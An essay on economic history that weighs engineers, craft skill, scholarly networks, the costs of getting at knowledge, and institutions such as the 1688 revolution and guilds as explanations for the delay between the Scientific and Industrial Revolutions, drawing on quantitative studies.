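In 1818 Henry Robinson Palmer told the first meeting of what became Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers that an engineer was "a mediator between the Philosopher and the working Mechanic". In *The Rise of the Engineer*, Hanlon (2022) traced this profession through 11,243 British patents from 1700 to 1849, matching by hand the patents that belonged to the same person. Hanlon also compared biographies of engineers with those of manufacturers and scientists, and found that the verb that most distinguished the engineers was "design".

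Engineers filed almost no patents before 1760. They accounted for about 10 per cent of patents in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20 per cent in the 1840s and just under 30 per cent in the 1860s. They averaged 2.1 patents each, compared with 1.5 for all inventors. They also worked on a wider range of technologies, had more co-inventors and were more likely to pay the high fees that kept a patent in force.

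Some of this rise could reflect inventors starting to call themselves engineers. In 1744 the natural philosopher J. T. Desaguliers warned readers against "Engineers and Projectors" who drew people into ruinous schemes. By 1834 Westminster Abbey had a colossal statue of Watt, and more inventors may have wanted to share the title of engineer. Joseph Bramah, for example, appeared in the patent records as a cabinet maker in 1778, an engine maker in 1785 and an engineer only from 1795.

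Hanlon used such careers to test whether the label "engineer" meant anything. After inventors began to call themselves engineers, they filed about 0.25 more patents a year, a large increase on an average of 0.32. This figure is inflated because inventors entered the data as engineers only by filing a patent, so their first year as engineers always included one. Leaving out that year reduces the increase to 0.07. The true figure probably lies between the two. Inventors may also have adopted the title because their work was already going well, so the increase does not prove that professional life made them more inventive.

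French patents from 1791 to 1843 show no similar rise. Engineers who patented in France were also more productive than other inventors, but there were few of them, and many were British. If engineers were important to growth, their scarcity could help explain why France industrialised later despite its excellent scientists.

*Knowledge, Human Capital and Economic Development* (Khan, 2016) examines the lives of 435 notable British inventors and reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that scarce human capital was probably not a significant factor in early industrial invention. Only 1 per cent of the inventors active before 1820 had formal qualifications in engineering, compared with 25 per cent in 1871–90. Even among those born in 1821–45, most had no education beyond school.

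Much of the disagreement is about what counts as human capital. William Fairbairn started as an apprentice millwright in a colliery, taught himself and became a Fellow of the Royal Society. Khan measures formal training, which leaves out most of what Fairbairn knew. Engineering courses appeared well after the profession did, so few early engineers could have had a degree in it. Khan's figures are good evidence that early inventors did not need university science, but weak evidence that technical skill was plentiful.

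### The people who could build machines

Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, argue that Britain's advantage lay in craftsmen who could adapt and improve other people's inventions. A great invention often worked badly at first, and many small improvements made it profitable. Of the 759 such people whose careers Meisenzahl and Mokyr collected, more than half had joined a scientific society, published on their techniques, or both. The share who did so among all good mechanics was probably lower, because craftsmen who published or joined societies were more likely to leave a record of their lives. Koschnick also finds that members of learned societies were more likely to combine theory and craft in their writing.

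Craft skill spread less easily than scientific knowledge. Mokyr argues that useful knowledge should have been fairly evenly distributed across Western Europe, but that the ability to use it profitably was not, because craftsmen learned much of their skill through personal contact.

French employers' hiring supports this. More than 10,000 English artisans worked in France in the early nineteenth century, many of them engineers and mechanics. The Risler brothers, who founded the first machine-building firm in southern Alsace, hired the engineer Job Dixon from Manchester. Their firm became the region's main supplier of modern spinning and weaving machinery and trained French engineers. French manufacturers would hardly have hired so many foreigners if they could have found the same skills at home or learned them from books.

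Differences within England suggest the same conclusion. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023), Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda compared the growth of English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew most in counties that had started with low wages and plentiful mechanical skills. Literacy, banks and nearby coal explained little of the difference in growth. A comparison of a few dozen counties is not conclusive, though, because those with many skilled metalworkers may have had other advantages.

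Industry also created skill, which explains part of the connection between the two. De Pleijt, Alessandro Nuvolari and Weisdorf found that English counties with more steam engines by 1800 had a larger share of skilled workers, but not better primary schooling. To check the direction of causation, they used the location of coal-bearing rock, which affected where people installed engines, and concluded that the engines had raised the demand for skill.

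### Sixty thousand scholars

The studies of engineers and craftsmen cover periods that start in the eighteenth century or shortly before. Curtis and de la Croix (2026), in *Seeds of Knowledge*, go back much further, with a database of 60,145 members of European universities and academies between 1000 and 1800. They drew the names from 535 sources, mostly institutional histories, so they did not select people for later fame. Most of these scholars count as discoverers rather than engineers, since the engineers of the Industrial Revolution were generally not academy members.

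Curtis and de la Croix measured each scholar's output by the number of publications in library catalogues, including new editions and translations. A simple count would have let a few authors swamp everyone else, so they used this weight, where p is the number of publications:

weight = ln(p + √(p² + 1))

A scholar with one publication has a weight of 0.88. Martin Luther, with 111,660, has a weight of 12.3, about 14 times as much. They then added up the weights of everyone born in each of 172 regions and compared the totals with the regions' income per person in 1900, the first year with enough regional estimates.

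Regions whose scholarly output was higher by the equivalent of a thousand minor scholars were 20.56 per cent richer in 1900. That is a large difference in scholarly output, about two standard deviations. The income figure includes comparisons between regions in different countries, so it also reflects anything else that made the more scholarly countries richer. Among regions of the same country, the difference in income is 14.5 per cent.

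A region's income was related to the kind of scholarship it produced as well as the amount. An algorithm sorted the 16,149 scholars for whom there was enough information into ten fields, based on the subjects of their publications. Among regions of the same country, those with 10 percentage points more of their scholarship in mathematics and physical science, and 10 points less in classics, were 12.9 per cent richer. The same shift from classics to botany went with 6.7 per cent higher income. Medicine had no clear relation to income, and law went with lower income.

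### Refugees as an experiment

Regions that were going to become rich anyway might also have produced more scholars. Curtis and de la Croix therefore looked for scholars who had moved for reasons unrelated to a region's prospects, and found three groups of refugees:

- Byzantine scholars who fled the Ottoman conquests, mostly to Italy
- Catholics who left Britain after the Reformation
- Huguenots, the French Protestants, who fled persecution in France

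They used the number of refugee scholars in a region as an instrument for how much scholarship its natives produced. Suppose that natives of regions with refugees went on to produce as much extra scholarship as 500 minor scholars would, and that these regions were 15 per cent richer in 1900. If the refugees affected income only through scholarship, a thousand minor scholars would raise a region's income by about 30 per cent.

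The table converts the coefficients into the difference in income for a thousand minor scholars, comparing regions within the same country.

| Method | Difference in income, 1900 |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 14% |
| All refugees as the instrument | 36% |
| Byzantines only | 27% |
| Huguenots only | 48% |
| British Catholics only | 42% |

Curtis and de la Croix think the instrument gives larger figures because publication counts are a noisy measure of scholarship, and noise lowers the estimate from a simple comparison. This is plausible, but the refugees may also have raised incomes in other ways. Huguenot craftsmen and merchants fled along with the scholars, and those who settled in Prussia made local firms more productive. If such people accounted for half of the 15 per cent in the example, a thousand minor scholars would add only about 15 per cent, much the same as in the simple comparison.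 Curtis and de la Croix estimate that this problem is unlikely to be severe. The Byzantine figure is the most reassuring because, as far as the study shows, those scholars arrived without a large community of craftsmen, and the result is still well above 14 per cent.

The timing supports the claim that refugees encouraged scholarship. Before the refugees arrived, the regions they went to had not been pulling ahead in scholarly output. Afterwards, output there rose for at least 200 years, most of all in the refugees' own fields. This is much better evidence that scholars produce new scholars than that they raise income.

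Surprisingly, scholars' birthplaces also predict income better than their workplaces. When Curtis and de la Croix counted scholars where they worked instead of where they were born, the difference in income fell from 14 per cent to under 4 per cent. If discoveries had directly improved local industry, we would expect workplaces to predict income better. They suggest that famous scholars inspired people from their home region to study. In 1835, for example, the 19-year-old George Boole, later a founder of modern logic, lectured on Newton in Lincoln, near Newton's birthplace. The birthplace result could also mean that regions with good schools and ambitious families produced both scholars and, later, successful businesses.

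### Did talent follow wealth?

Rich places can afford schools, books and machines, so wealth could explain both the elites and the growth. In France, *Encyclopédie* subscribers were well off. Their cities did not grow unusually fast before 1750, but wealth could still be the cause, since the rich may have had few machines worth buying until then.

Squicciarini and Voigtländer have better evidence against this explanation. The number of noble families in a region, which they use to measure wealth, predicted city growth only where there were also many subscribers. Subscriptions also mattered less in the metal industry than in textiles, which needed less capital. Cities with scientific societies before 1750 also grew faster afterwards, so the pattern cannot be the result of early industrial wealth paying for subscriptions in the 1770s. However, the number of noble families is a poor measure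 of how much merchants could invest, and Squicciarini and Voigtländer accept that access to finance probably contributed to growth.

For Europe as a whole, Curtis and de la Croix used scholars with weak ties to their birthplace to test whether prosperous regions simply produced more talent. If they did, the output of scholars who left or died young should predict later income as well as the output of those who stayed, but it did not. These results are very imprecise, because scholars who died before 40 produced only 4 per cent of total output and those who probably fled religious conflict 3 per cent. The comparison between scholars who died in their home region and the much larger group who died elsewhere is more useful. Output by those who stayed clearly predicted income, while output by those who left did not.

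Later evidence from the United States also supports a separate role for technical skill. In *Engineering Growth*, Maloney and Valencia Caicedo (2022) found that American counties with one standard deviation more engineers in 1880 have incomes about 10 per cent higher today, after controlling for literacy and the numbers of lawyers and physicians. They used a federal college programme of 1862 as an instrument for the number of engineers. But industry was well established by 1880, so the result cannot show what started it.

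### How fast these groups grew

Scholars were not scarce in any obvious sense before 1800. *Flora, Cosmos, Salvatio* (de la Croix, Scebba and Zanardello, 2026) counts about 200 universities and 150 academies of science in Europe between 1084 and 1793. The share of scholars in mathematics and physical science did not rise sharply during the Scientific Revolution. Scholars born before 1600 also seem to predict income in 1900 about as well as those born later, though neither estimate is precise. None of this suggests that incomes could grow only once the number of scholars in Europe had passed some threshold.

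The number of engineers fits the timing of the takeoff far better, but industry itself caused some of the growth in their numbers. According to Alec Skempton, a historian of civil engineering, there was too little work before 1760 to support a body of trained engineers. Before 1750, people with little experience oversaw most large projects. Once canals and harbours provided steady work, established engineers took on assistants and trained the next generation.

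Craftsmen learned from other craftsmen, so craft skill could have spread slowly enough to cause a long delay. Suppose a country has 100 expert mechanics and needs 10,000, and a generation lasts 30 years. If each mechanic trains two successors, the country needs about 200 years. If each trains 1.5, it needs about 340 years, almost exactly the length of the lag. But the starting number and the target are invented, and small changes in the number of successors can change the wait by a century or more. Training could also speed up when employers wanted it. French workers learned quickly from the British mechanics, and within a generation or so French employers needed fewer foreigners.

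Historians would need to know how many craftsmen there were from 1450 onwards to test whether a shortage of them caused the lag. De Pleijt and Weisdorf's data come closest, but less than 5 per cent of the 30,000 workers they classified were top craftsmen, which is about 1,500 at most over more than three centuries. Job titles are also a poor measure of how good these workers were. There is even less evidence on designers, because the patents Hanlon studied begin in 1700 and few people called themselves engineers before 1760. A shortage of engineers could help explain why growth stayed slow until the late eighteenth century, but English productivity had been rising since about 1600, long before the profession existed.

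## How knowledge reached the people who could use it

People cannot use a discovery they have never heard of or cannot follow. Access cost is the money, time and effort a person needs to find and understand existing knowledge. Mokyr (2005) argues in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* that inventions become more likely as it gets easier to learn about existing theory and the techniques already in use. If access costs stayed high for centuries, useful knowledge could have built up for a long time without raising incomes.

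### From an experiment to a working mill

Smeaton published his waterwheel experiments in the *Philosophical Transactions*, the journal of the Royal Society. Imagine a mill owner in Silesia, in Prussia, with an inefficient undershot wheel. To benefit from Smeaton's work, the owner has to:

1. learn that an English engineer has tested waterwheels
2. get hold of the journal
3. understand it, which takes some English and arithmetic
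4. trust the results, although Smeaton used a small model
5. adapt the design to the local stream and find a carpenter who can build it.

An owner who fails at any of these five steps keeps the old wheel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 owners could benefit and that half of those who reach each step get past it. About 31 would build a better wheel. If everyone could get the journal free, the number would rise only to about 62, but if 80 per cent got past each step, it would rise to about 328.

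Printing mainly helped with one step, getting hold of knowledge. On this reasoning, cheap books alone could have had little effect, while smaller improvements at every step could have had a large one. In the example the steps are unrelated, but in practice a well-connected owner would get past most of them easily and an isolated one might fail at several.

### Letters

Letter writers could ask each other for an explanation or for proof that a method worked, which they could not do with a book. In 1635 the English government opened the royal postal network to the public. Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2026) studied the effects in *The Rise of the Knowledge Economy*, using a database of about 56,000 letters written by roughly 9,000 people between 1570 and 1769.

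They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among those a reform affected with the change among those it affected less or not at all. In an invented example, towns on a postal route went from 10 letters a year to 25, while other towns went from 10 to 15. The method assumes that the towns on the route would also have gained 5 letters without the reform, and attributes the other 10 to the reform.

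The reform substantially increased correspondence. Exchanges between scholars and professionals intensified, the kind of contact Mokyr thinks theory and craft needed. Cervellati and colleagues also sorted around 30,000 letters by topic, using software that derived the topics from the letters. They found a sizeable effect on letters about useful knowledge. Biographies of the period also point to an effect on innovation.

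The surviving letters are a small and unusual sample. The database averages 280 letters a year for all of England and Wales, and archives are more likely to hold a famous scholar's papers than a millwright's. This would bias the result if letters from well-connected places became more likely to survive after 1635. The reform also came a little late to have started English productivity growth, which Bouscasse and colleagues date to about 1600, but that date is uncertain enough that the post could have contributed early on.

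Two centuries later, sending a letter was still expensive. Postage depended on distance until 1840, when the Uniform Penny Post began charging one penny for a standard letter to anywhere in Great Britain. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues (2022) examined who cited whom in the *Philosophical Transactions* in the ten years before and after the change. Citations increased most between scientists whose postage had fallen most. Scientists cited each other less the farther apart they were, partly because of the cost of communication, and the reform removed about 70 per cent of that part of the decline.

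Places that gained more from cheap postage also produced more patents, even after Hanlon and colleagues allowed for population and access to markets. This is good evidence that access costs held back invention, because the reform changed the price of sending letters but not of moving goods or people. But by 1840 British income per person had already been growing quickly for about two decades, so rapid growth could start without cheap postage.

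### Economic societies in Germany

Economic societies tried to help with every step at once, collecting useful knowledge and encouraging people to apply it to the local economy. The first appeared in Edinburgh in 1723, Dublin in 1731 and London in 1754. German rulers and officials founded many more after the Seven Years' War of 1756–63, hoping to revive their damaged economies.

Cinnirella, Hornung and Koschnick (2025), in *Flow of Ideas*, collected the membership lists of 15 German societies founded between 1764 and 1798. The lists contain 3,695 names, and the researchers could locate 3,302 of them. Membership ranged from 72 in Kassel to 643 in Leipzig. Government officials were the largest group. Most societies would admit anyone who applied, but membership fees kept out the poor.

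Members read about new techniques, including some from abroad, in the societies' journals. By 1806 the society in Breslau, the capital of Silesia, subscribed to the *Philosophical Transactions*, so the mill owner could have read it there. Lectures helped members understand what they read. Several societies sent out instructions for new methods and asked members to report how well they worked, and these reports gave others a reason to trust the methods. The society in Burghausen required every member to contribute an experiment, an observation or a written communication each year. In 1792 the Potsdam society offered ten gold coins for a plough that any commoner could build.

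Some of this knowledge reached craftsmen who were not members. The Hamburg society's drawing school had 222 students in 1792, 112 of them carpenters. In Lübeck, three members of the society had taught more than 1,000 journeymen and apprentices free of charge by 1836.

To measure the long-run effect, Cinnirella and colleagues divided Germany into 2,698 squares, each 15 kilometres across. They compared each square's number of members with its number of valuable patents between 1877 and 1914, counting only those kept in force for at least ten years. After adjustments for geography, city populations and the state each square belonged to in 1789, squares with twice as many members had 21 per cent more of these patents. The average square had 1.2 members and 9.6 patents, so one extra member was associated with about two extra patents over 38 years. Squares with twice as many members also had 16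 per cent more exhibitors at the 1873 World's Fair in Vienna.

Curious and ambitious people may have been more likely to join a society. Cinnirella and colleagues therefore used distance to the nearest society's seat as an instrument, since members who lived farther away found it harder to attend meetings or use the library. With this method, they estimated that doubling membership increased the number of patents and exhibitors by about 25 per cent.

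The instrument works only if the seats were not already in unusually promising places. Nine of the 17 seats were in towns with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants, and areas near a seat had not been attracting more notable scientists before the societies existed. But seats were more common near rivers and seaports and in self-governing cities. Cinnirella and colleagues adjusted for these differences, then repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time using 17 randomly chosen places as the seats. The real seats had a larger effect than at least 99 per cent of the random sets.

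The result is weakest in a comparison of areas whose members belonged to the same society. The estimated link with patents falls by half and becomes much less certain. This could mean that having a society nearby mattered more than how many people joined it.

The best evidence that knowledge travelled through the societies is that places with members in the same society later developed similar industries. They patented similar technologies, and shared membership mattered about as much as a railway link. Places whose members belonged to different societies showed no such similarity. In Saxony, pairs of counties with members in the Leipzig society became more likely to open factories in the same textile industries, but only after the society was founded in 1764. General prosperity would not easily explain this pattern.

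The societies may also have spread knowledge by training people. Areas with more society members set up vocational schools earlier. In Prussia, these areas also had more highly skilled mechanics by 1849, but not more craftsmen of other kinds. Cinnirella and colleagues cannot separate the effects of training from those of conversation and personal contacts.

Galofré-Vilà (2023), in *The Diffusion of Knowledge during the British Industrial Revolution*, links invention in English counties to the number of Masonic lodges, friendly societies, libraries and booksellers. Dowey (2017), in *Mind over matter*, finds a similar relationship when measuring invention by patents and exhibits at the Great Exhibition of 1851, and argues that these institutions grew out of the Enlightenment rather than industry. This argument is less convincing for booksellers and libraries than for scientific societies, because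 booksellers and libraries needed customers, whom industrial growth may have supplied.

### Patent specifications

A patent specification is a written description of an invention, often with drawings. English judges came to regard it as the inventor's side of a bargain, in which the public learned how the invention worked in return for granting a 14-year monopoly. In the 1785 case against Arkwright, Justice Buller said that patentees must describe an invention so that "others may be taught by it".

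According to the National Archives' catalogue entry *Chancery*, inventors supplied a specification for fewer than a fifth of patents between 1711 and 1734. From 1734 a patent was valid only if its owner submitted a full specification on time. Inventors took this seriously because courts often annulled patents with poor descriptions. *The British patent system during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852* (Bottomley, 2016) quotes a 1769 letter in which Watt explained that he had added drawings to his specification for this reason.

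Patent specifications supplied technical information that was hard to find elsewhere, because few scientific books dealt with the practical problems of early industry and manufacturers had little reason to write down methods that their competitors could copy. Anyone could read the specifications for a small fee, and Boulton complained to the Board of Trade in 1785 that foreigners were using them to take British inventions abroad.

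Finding the right specification was difficult. Inventors could submit it to any of three offices in London, so a reader who did not know which one held it might have to try all three. A mechanic in Manchester had to travel to London or pay someone to make a copy. *The Repertory of arts and manufactures*, a periodical that began in 1794, printed some specifications together with practical papers from learned societies, but it was selective and often late. William Nicholson patented a printing machine in 1790, but the description first appeared in print in 1796. Officials printed specifications routinely only after an Act of 1852. Bennet Woodcroft then compiled a subject index with about 150 headings and another listing which office held each of the old documents.

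If specifications helped inventors, the rule of 1734 should have had the most effect where people could easily read them. Cox (2020), in *Patent disclosure and England's early industrial revolution*, found a jump in patents per head in 1734, but only in London. London inventors also began to respond to patents differently from inventors elsewhere in the country. A change in the value of patents should have affected inventors everywhere, so comparing London with the rest of the country is a good test of access. But the English took out only a handful of patents a year in the 1730s, and something else could have encouraged London's inventors at about the same time.

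Patent specifications also left out much of what craftsmen knew. *Secrets for Sale?*, a study of the Staffordshire pottery industry from 1750 to 1851, finds that patenting was uncommon there. To learn a rival's glaze, a potter would usually have had to hire one of the rival's workers or be on good terms with the rival.

### How much of the lag access costs could explain

The table gives the main changes in date order.

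| Date | Change | What became easier |
|---|---|---|
| 1450–1500 | Printing cut book prices by two-thirds | Getting hold of a text |
| 1635 | The English public could use the royal post | Asking questions at a distance |
| 1723 onwards | Economic societies in Britain and Ireland, then Germany | Every step, at least for members |
| 1734 | Specifications became standard | Reading about inventions in London |
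| 1794 | A periodical printed selected specifications | Reading about them elsewhere |
| 1840 | The Penny Post | Asking questions at a distance |
| 1852 | Printing and indexing of all specifications | Learning that an invention existed |

Several of these changes came in the eighteenth century, which fits Koschnick's finding that theory and craft began to improve each other around 1740. But growth partly caused some of them. For example, a publisher could sell a magazine of patents in 1794 because by then many people wanted to read about machines.

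The only estimate of the effect on growth compares Britain with France. Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2026), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, built a model in which inventors must pay to acquire the knowledge behind a technology. They used patents to estimate how much inventive effort each country put into each technology, then inferred the access costs that would explain the pattern. As a check, they counted printed works in English and French. Technologies with lower estimated access costs in Britain had more English publications relative to French ones.

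In the model, lower access costs raised British growth by about half a percentage point a year at first, and by about 0.1 points after three decades. British industrial output grew 0.6 to 1.2 points faster than French output in the early nineteenth century, so lower access costs could explain between two-fifths and four-fifths of the gap while their effect was at its peak. This probably overstates the importance of books, letters and societies. Rosenberger and colleagues also count apprenticeship as a form of access, so their figure includes some of Britain's advantage in craft skill. The estimate also cannot explain why Britain grew faster in 1800 than in 1500.

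Printing is a problem for any explanation based on access, because the price of books fell sharply by 1500, yet English productivity did not rise for another century. Defenders can answer that readers still found it hard to understand, trust or adapt what they read. This may be true, but they could say the same whenever easier access had no effect. To make the claim testable, they would have to name techniques that were in print by 1550 and would have raised English output if more people had known about them.

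Poor access to knowledge can delay growth only if useful knowledge exists. English printers published very few scientific titles before 1650. If theory was good enough by 1650, and craftsmen lacked only access to it until about 1740, poor access accounts for about 90 of the lag's 350 years. If craftsmen needed the physics of Newton's *Principia*, published in 1687, the figure is closer to 50. Both figures are probably too high, because theory kept improving during both periods.

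## Whether institutions were the missing ingredient

A mill owner who understood and believed Smeaton's results could still have good reasons to keep the old wheel. The landlord might raise the rent as soon as the mill earned more, a guild might stop the owner from hiring the right carpenter, or customers might not pay because no court would make them. Economists call the rules that govern such matters "institutions", including laws, customs and the ways people enforce them. The institutional explanation of the lag is that new knowledge raises income only where people can profit from using it, enter the trades that use it and rely on contracts.

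Someone will pay for a new technique only if:

(1 − p) × R > C

Suppose that a better wheel costs £100 and would earn £110, but somebody else might take the earnings. If the chance of that is 15 per cent, the owner can expect only £93.50 and keeps the old wheel. If the chance falls to 5 per cent, the expected earnings rise to £104.50 and the new wheel is worth building. Better knowledge can have the same effect, since a design that earns £120 is worth building even at a 15 per cent risk. Secure property is therefore not strictly necessary in this example, but the less secure it is, the more a technique has to earn. At a 50 per cent risk, the wheel would have to earn twice its cost.

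### Limits on rulers

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that a ruler's promise to respect property is worth little unless something forces the ruler to keep it. A king who is losing a war may gain more by seizing money today than he loses by being unable to borrow later. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal and made his lenders renew the loan year after year. The Crown repaid them in 1628, after his death.

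In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, opponents of James II replaced him with William III and Mary II. According to North and Weingast, the Crown then needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of loans, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, or from 2–3 per cent of national income to around 40 per cent. The government paid 14 per cent interest on its first long-term loan in 1693, but borrowed at 3 per cent in the 1730s. North and Weingast took these changes as a sign that private property in general had become safer.

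Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue that Atlantic trade first enriched a class of merchants, who then demanded secure property rights and won them through the Civil War of 1642–51 and the revolution of 1688.

### Patents, guilds and land

A patent lets an inventor charge for an idea that competitors could otherwise copy for nothing. Mokyr doubts that England's patent system was a major cause of the Industrial Revolution, although it was more than a century older and so cannot have been a result of it. Inventors took out few patents before 1750, and they patented only about one in six important inventions. Most craftsmen could not afford a patent until 1851. Some patents also held up other inventors, as when Watt used his to block high-pressure steam engines.

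Patents may still have encouraged invention by working like a lottery. Mokyr thinks inventors as a group probably lost money, but a few famous fortunes led others to overrate their chances. Suppose 100 inventors spend £200 each, one earns £10,000 and the rest earn nothing. Together they lose £10,000, but the country gains if the successful machine's benefits to everyone total more than the £20,000 the inventors spent. This could help explain the surge of invention after 1760, but not why the same law had attracted so few inventors in its first century.

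Guilds were associations of masters that decided who could practise a trade and often how. They could keep out newcomers and new methods, but they also organised training. David de la Croix, Matthias Doepke and Mokyr have modelled how craft techniques spread when apprentices learn from several masters and adopt the best method they see. Techniques spread slowly if boys train only with relatives, faster if guilds let them learn from other members, and fastest in an open market for training. Suppose potters' methods produce anywhere from 0 to 100 pots a day, with every number equally likely. On average, an apprentice who learns one master's method will make 50 pots a day, one who can pick the better of two methods will make 67, and one who can pick the best of four will make 80.

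English guilds were fairly weak. Masters and apprentices made their own contracts, and local authorities and courts increasingly enforced them. If this system trained the craftsmen who built Britain's machines, as Mokyr suggests, then craft skill was partly a product of institutions, and skill and institutions are not really rival explanations.

Henry VIII closed England's monasteries in the 1530s, confiscated their land and sold much of it. The new owners could sell it again, borrow against it and keep what they gained by improving it. Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found that English parishes where monasteries had earned more income went on to have more textile mills and a larger share of people working outside farming. But monks may have chosen places with good streams and roads, which would have suited mills even without the land sales.

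Robert Allen puts more weight on small farmers. Royal courts had protected some landholders since the twelfth century. Serfdom collapsed after the Black Death as landlords competed for scarce workers, and the Crown later protected tenants from eviction. By the sixteenth century, many of these small farmers, known as yeomen, had rights secure enough for them to gain from better farming methods.

### Growth before the revolution

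Bouscasse and colleagues infer from wages and population that English productivity began to grow around 1600. In the simplest version of their calculation, productivity had risen by 34 per cent by 1680. It grew by 3.2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2 per cent from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5 per cent from 1680 to 1810. There was no jump after the Civil War or the revolution of 1688.

If productivity growth began in 1600, the revolution of 1688 did not start it. That date is uncertain, and growth may have begun after 1680, but it is still the best evidence against the idea that the revolution started it. North and Weingast accepted that the economy had been expanding before 1688. They argued that it could not have continued to develop without the new limits on the Crown, which is consistent with a start in 1600.

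Older reforms fit the timing better. Henry VIII sold the monastic lands about two generations before 1600, and the yeomen had also risen early enough. Parliament formalised poor relief in 1601, which may have made it less risky for people to give up their land and work for wages. But other changes were early enough too. London's population grew from 55,000 in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, skilled refugees arrived from the continent, and merchants founded the East India Company in 1600. Timing can rule out causes that came too late, but it isn't enough to identify which of these earlier changes mattered.

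Nor can the productivity figures show whether techniques or rules improved, since they include gains from new forms of land ownership.

### The argument over 1688

Gregory Clark found that rates of return on private assets hardly changed after 1688, or even during the upheavals earlier that century. He concluded that English property had been secure since at least 1600. Hodgson argues in *1688 and All That* that it had been relatively secure since the thirteenth century. If Hodgson is right, insecure property also cannot explain why the first 150 years of printing did so little for English productivity.

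The fall in the government's interest rate is weaker evidence than it looks. It took four decades and started from a rate that lenders charged during a war with France. Before the revolution, the Crown had paid between 6 and 30 per cent on small short-term loans. Allen objects that cheap government borrowing had only a remote connection to Watt's steam engine.

In *Design and evolution in institutional development*, Murrell (2017) looked for a turning point in each of 58 data series, most of them covering 1640 to 1760, by finding the year that best divides the series into two periods with different averages. If the revolution of 1688 had transformed England, many of these turning points should have come soon after it. Murrell found 29 before 1688, where chance would have put about 16, and 18 between 1688 and 1710, about as many as chance would produce.

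The table gives a few of the series. All of them rose after the break.

| Series | Year of break | 90% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Farm output | 1660 | 1650–1670 |
| English publications | 1679 | 1674–1686 |
| Labourers' real wages | 1685 | 1682–1687 |
| Acts of Parliament changing rights over family estates | 1688 | 1684–1689 |
| Direct tax revenue | 1689 | 1687–1690 |
| Total government revenue | 1692 | 1691–1693 |
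| Total national output | 1722 | 1719–1723 |

Taxation and Parliament's work on estates changed almost exactly when North and Weingast's theory predicts, but production and wages did not. This fits the view that the revolution strengthened the state more than it changed the economy, at least at first. But the test would miss a slow effect. If safer property had gradually raised investment over fifty years, the break in output could easily have come in the 1720s. The 58 series also overlap, since 18 of them measure prices.

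Murrell also checked the clauses of the two main laws, the Bill of Rights of 1689 and the Act of Settlement of 1701. Most clauses either restated existing practice or did not last. One barred servants of the Crown from the House of Commons, but Parliament later undermined it with 116 statutes. The few new rules that survived were mainly about religion.

Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that the formal rules barely changed. The Declaration of Rights said only that parliaments should meet frequently, and Parliament had already abolished the royal courts in 1641. But they consider 1688 a turning point because Parliament gained power in practice. It met every year from 1689, in sessions averaging 112 days, almost twice as long as before, and passed more than twice as many statutes per session. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional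 Watershed?*, points to different reforms from North and Weingast's and argues that the reforms he identifies were revolutionary despite having precedents.

These are good answers to Murrell's legal argument, since an old rule can matter a great deal once somebody can enforce it. They also suggest how politics might have affected production. A Parliament that met every year could pass many more acts for roads, rivers and enclosures. By 1724 boats could use more than 1,160 miles of English river, twice as many as a century earlier, and one of the main bursts of improvement came around 1700. Such projects would have helped trade more than invention. Mokyr similarly criticizes North's approach as a whole for assuming that people will innovate as soon as their property is safe.

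### Württemberg and the Dutch Republic

Württemberg had books and schools, with about 400 parish schools by 1600 and compulsory attendance from 1649 for both sexes between the ages of 7 and 14. According to Ogilvie and colleagues, it also had an unusually strong parliament. But its guilds and privileged merchant companies kept control of trade, and it industrialised late. In 1913 its income per person was still 88 per cent of the German average.

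Limits on the ruler were therefore not enough. A strong parliament protects whatever rights its members value, which may include a guild's right to keep competitors out. Württemberg fits much better with the theory that closed trades held back growth. The last guild rules ended in 1862, and the districts around Wildberg and Auingen then acquired paper mills, textile works and cement plants. But railways arrived in the same period, and by then manufacturers could buy machines that others had spent a century improving. The guilds may have delayed industry by decades, but Württemberg's history alone is not enough to establish the length of the delay.

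The Dutch case is harder for institutional theories to explain. Dutch merchants had commercial courts, marine insurance and bills of exchange. Just before the revolution of 1688, Holland was borrowing £5 million at 4 per cent, terms the English Crown could not get. The Dutch also had patents from the late 1580s and granted 119 in the 1620s, but very few in the eighteenth century.

Broadberry and Wallis estimate that productivity in Holland grew quickly at first, by 0.64 per cent a year from 1540 to 1620, but then fell by 1.04 per cent a year until 1665 and barely grew from then until 1800. Compounding these rates gives a rise of 67 per cent followed by a fall of 38 per cent, which left productivity in 1665 only about 4 per cent higher than in 1540. Some of the fall may be an error in the data, because craftsmen rarely lose so much of their knowledge. Poor harvests, lost markets and idle ships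 could also have lowered measured productivity. But Dutch growth stopped even though the country had many of the institutions that economists recommend, as well as plenty of books and scientists.

### Separating institutions from skill

Places with good institutions often have skilled people too, so a convincing test of either has to hold the other constant. English counties come close to allowing such a test because they shared the same Parliament, patent law and court system. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda found that industry grew most in the counties with low wages and plentiful mechanical skills, a pattern that national institutions cannot explain.

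Curtis and de la Croix's study of scholars allows a rough comparison across Europe. Differences between countries account for almost a third of the link they found between a region's scholarship and its later income. Institutions may be part of this, along with coal, wars and everything else that varied from one country to another.

Both comparisons show that skill or scholarship mattered where national institutions were the same, but they don't measure the effect of institutions at a given level of skill. Baten and van Zanden come closer to measuring it by including books and limits on rulers in one equation, and they find that both predicted better wages. But the equation covers only eight countries and includes no measure of guild rules or patents.

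### Institutions that prevent setbacks

Perhaps institutions sustained growth rather than started it. Britain's growth sped up after 1800 because bad years did less damage, and Broadberry and Wallis attribute this to a change from identity rules to impersonal ones. Under identity rules, the law treats people according to who they are. Suppose a merchant has a monopoly on salt because a duke favours him, and dozens of traders depend on his credit. If the duke loses power, the merchant loses the monopoly, the traders lose their credit, and the economy shrinks. Under impersonal rules, their contracts would remain valid whoever was in power.

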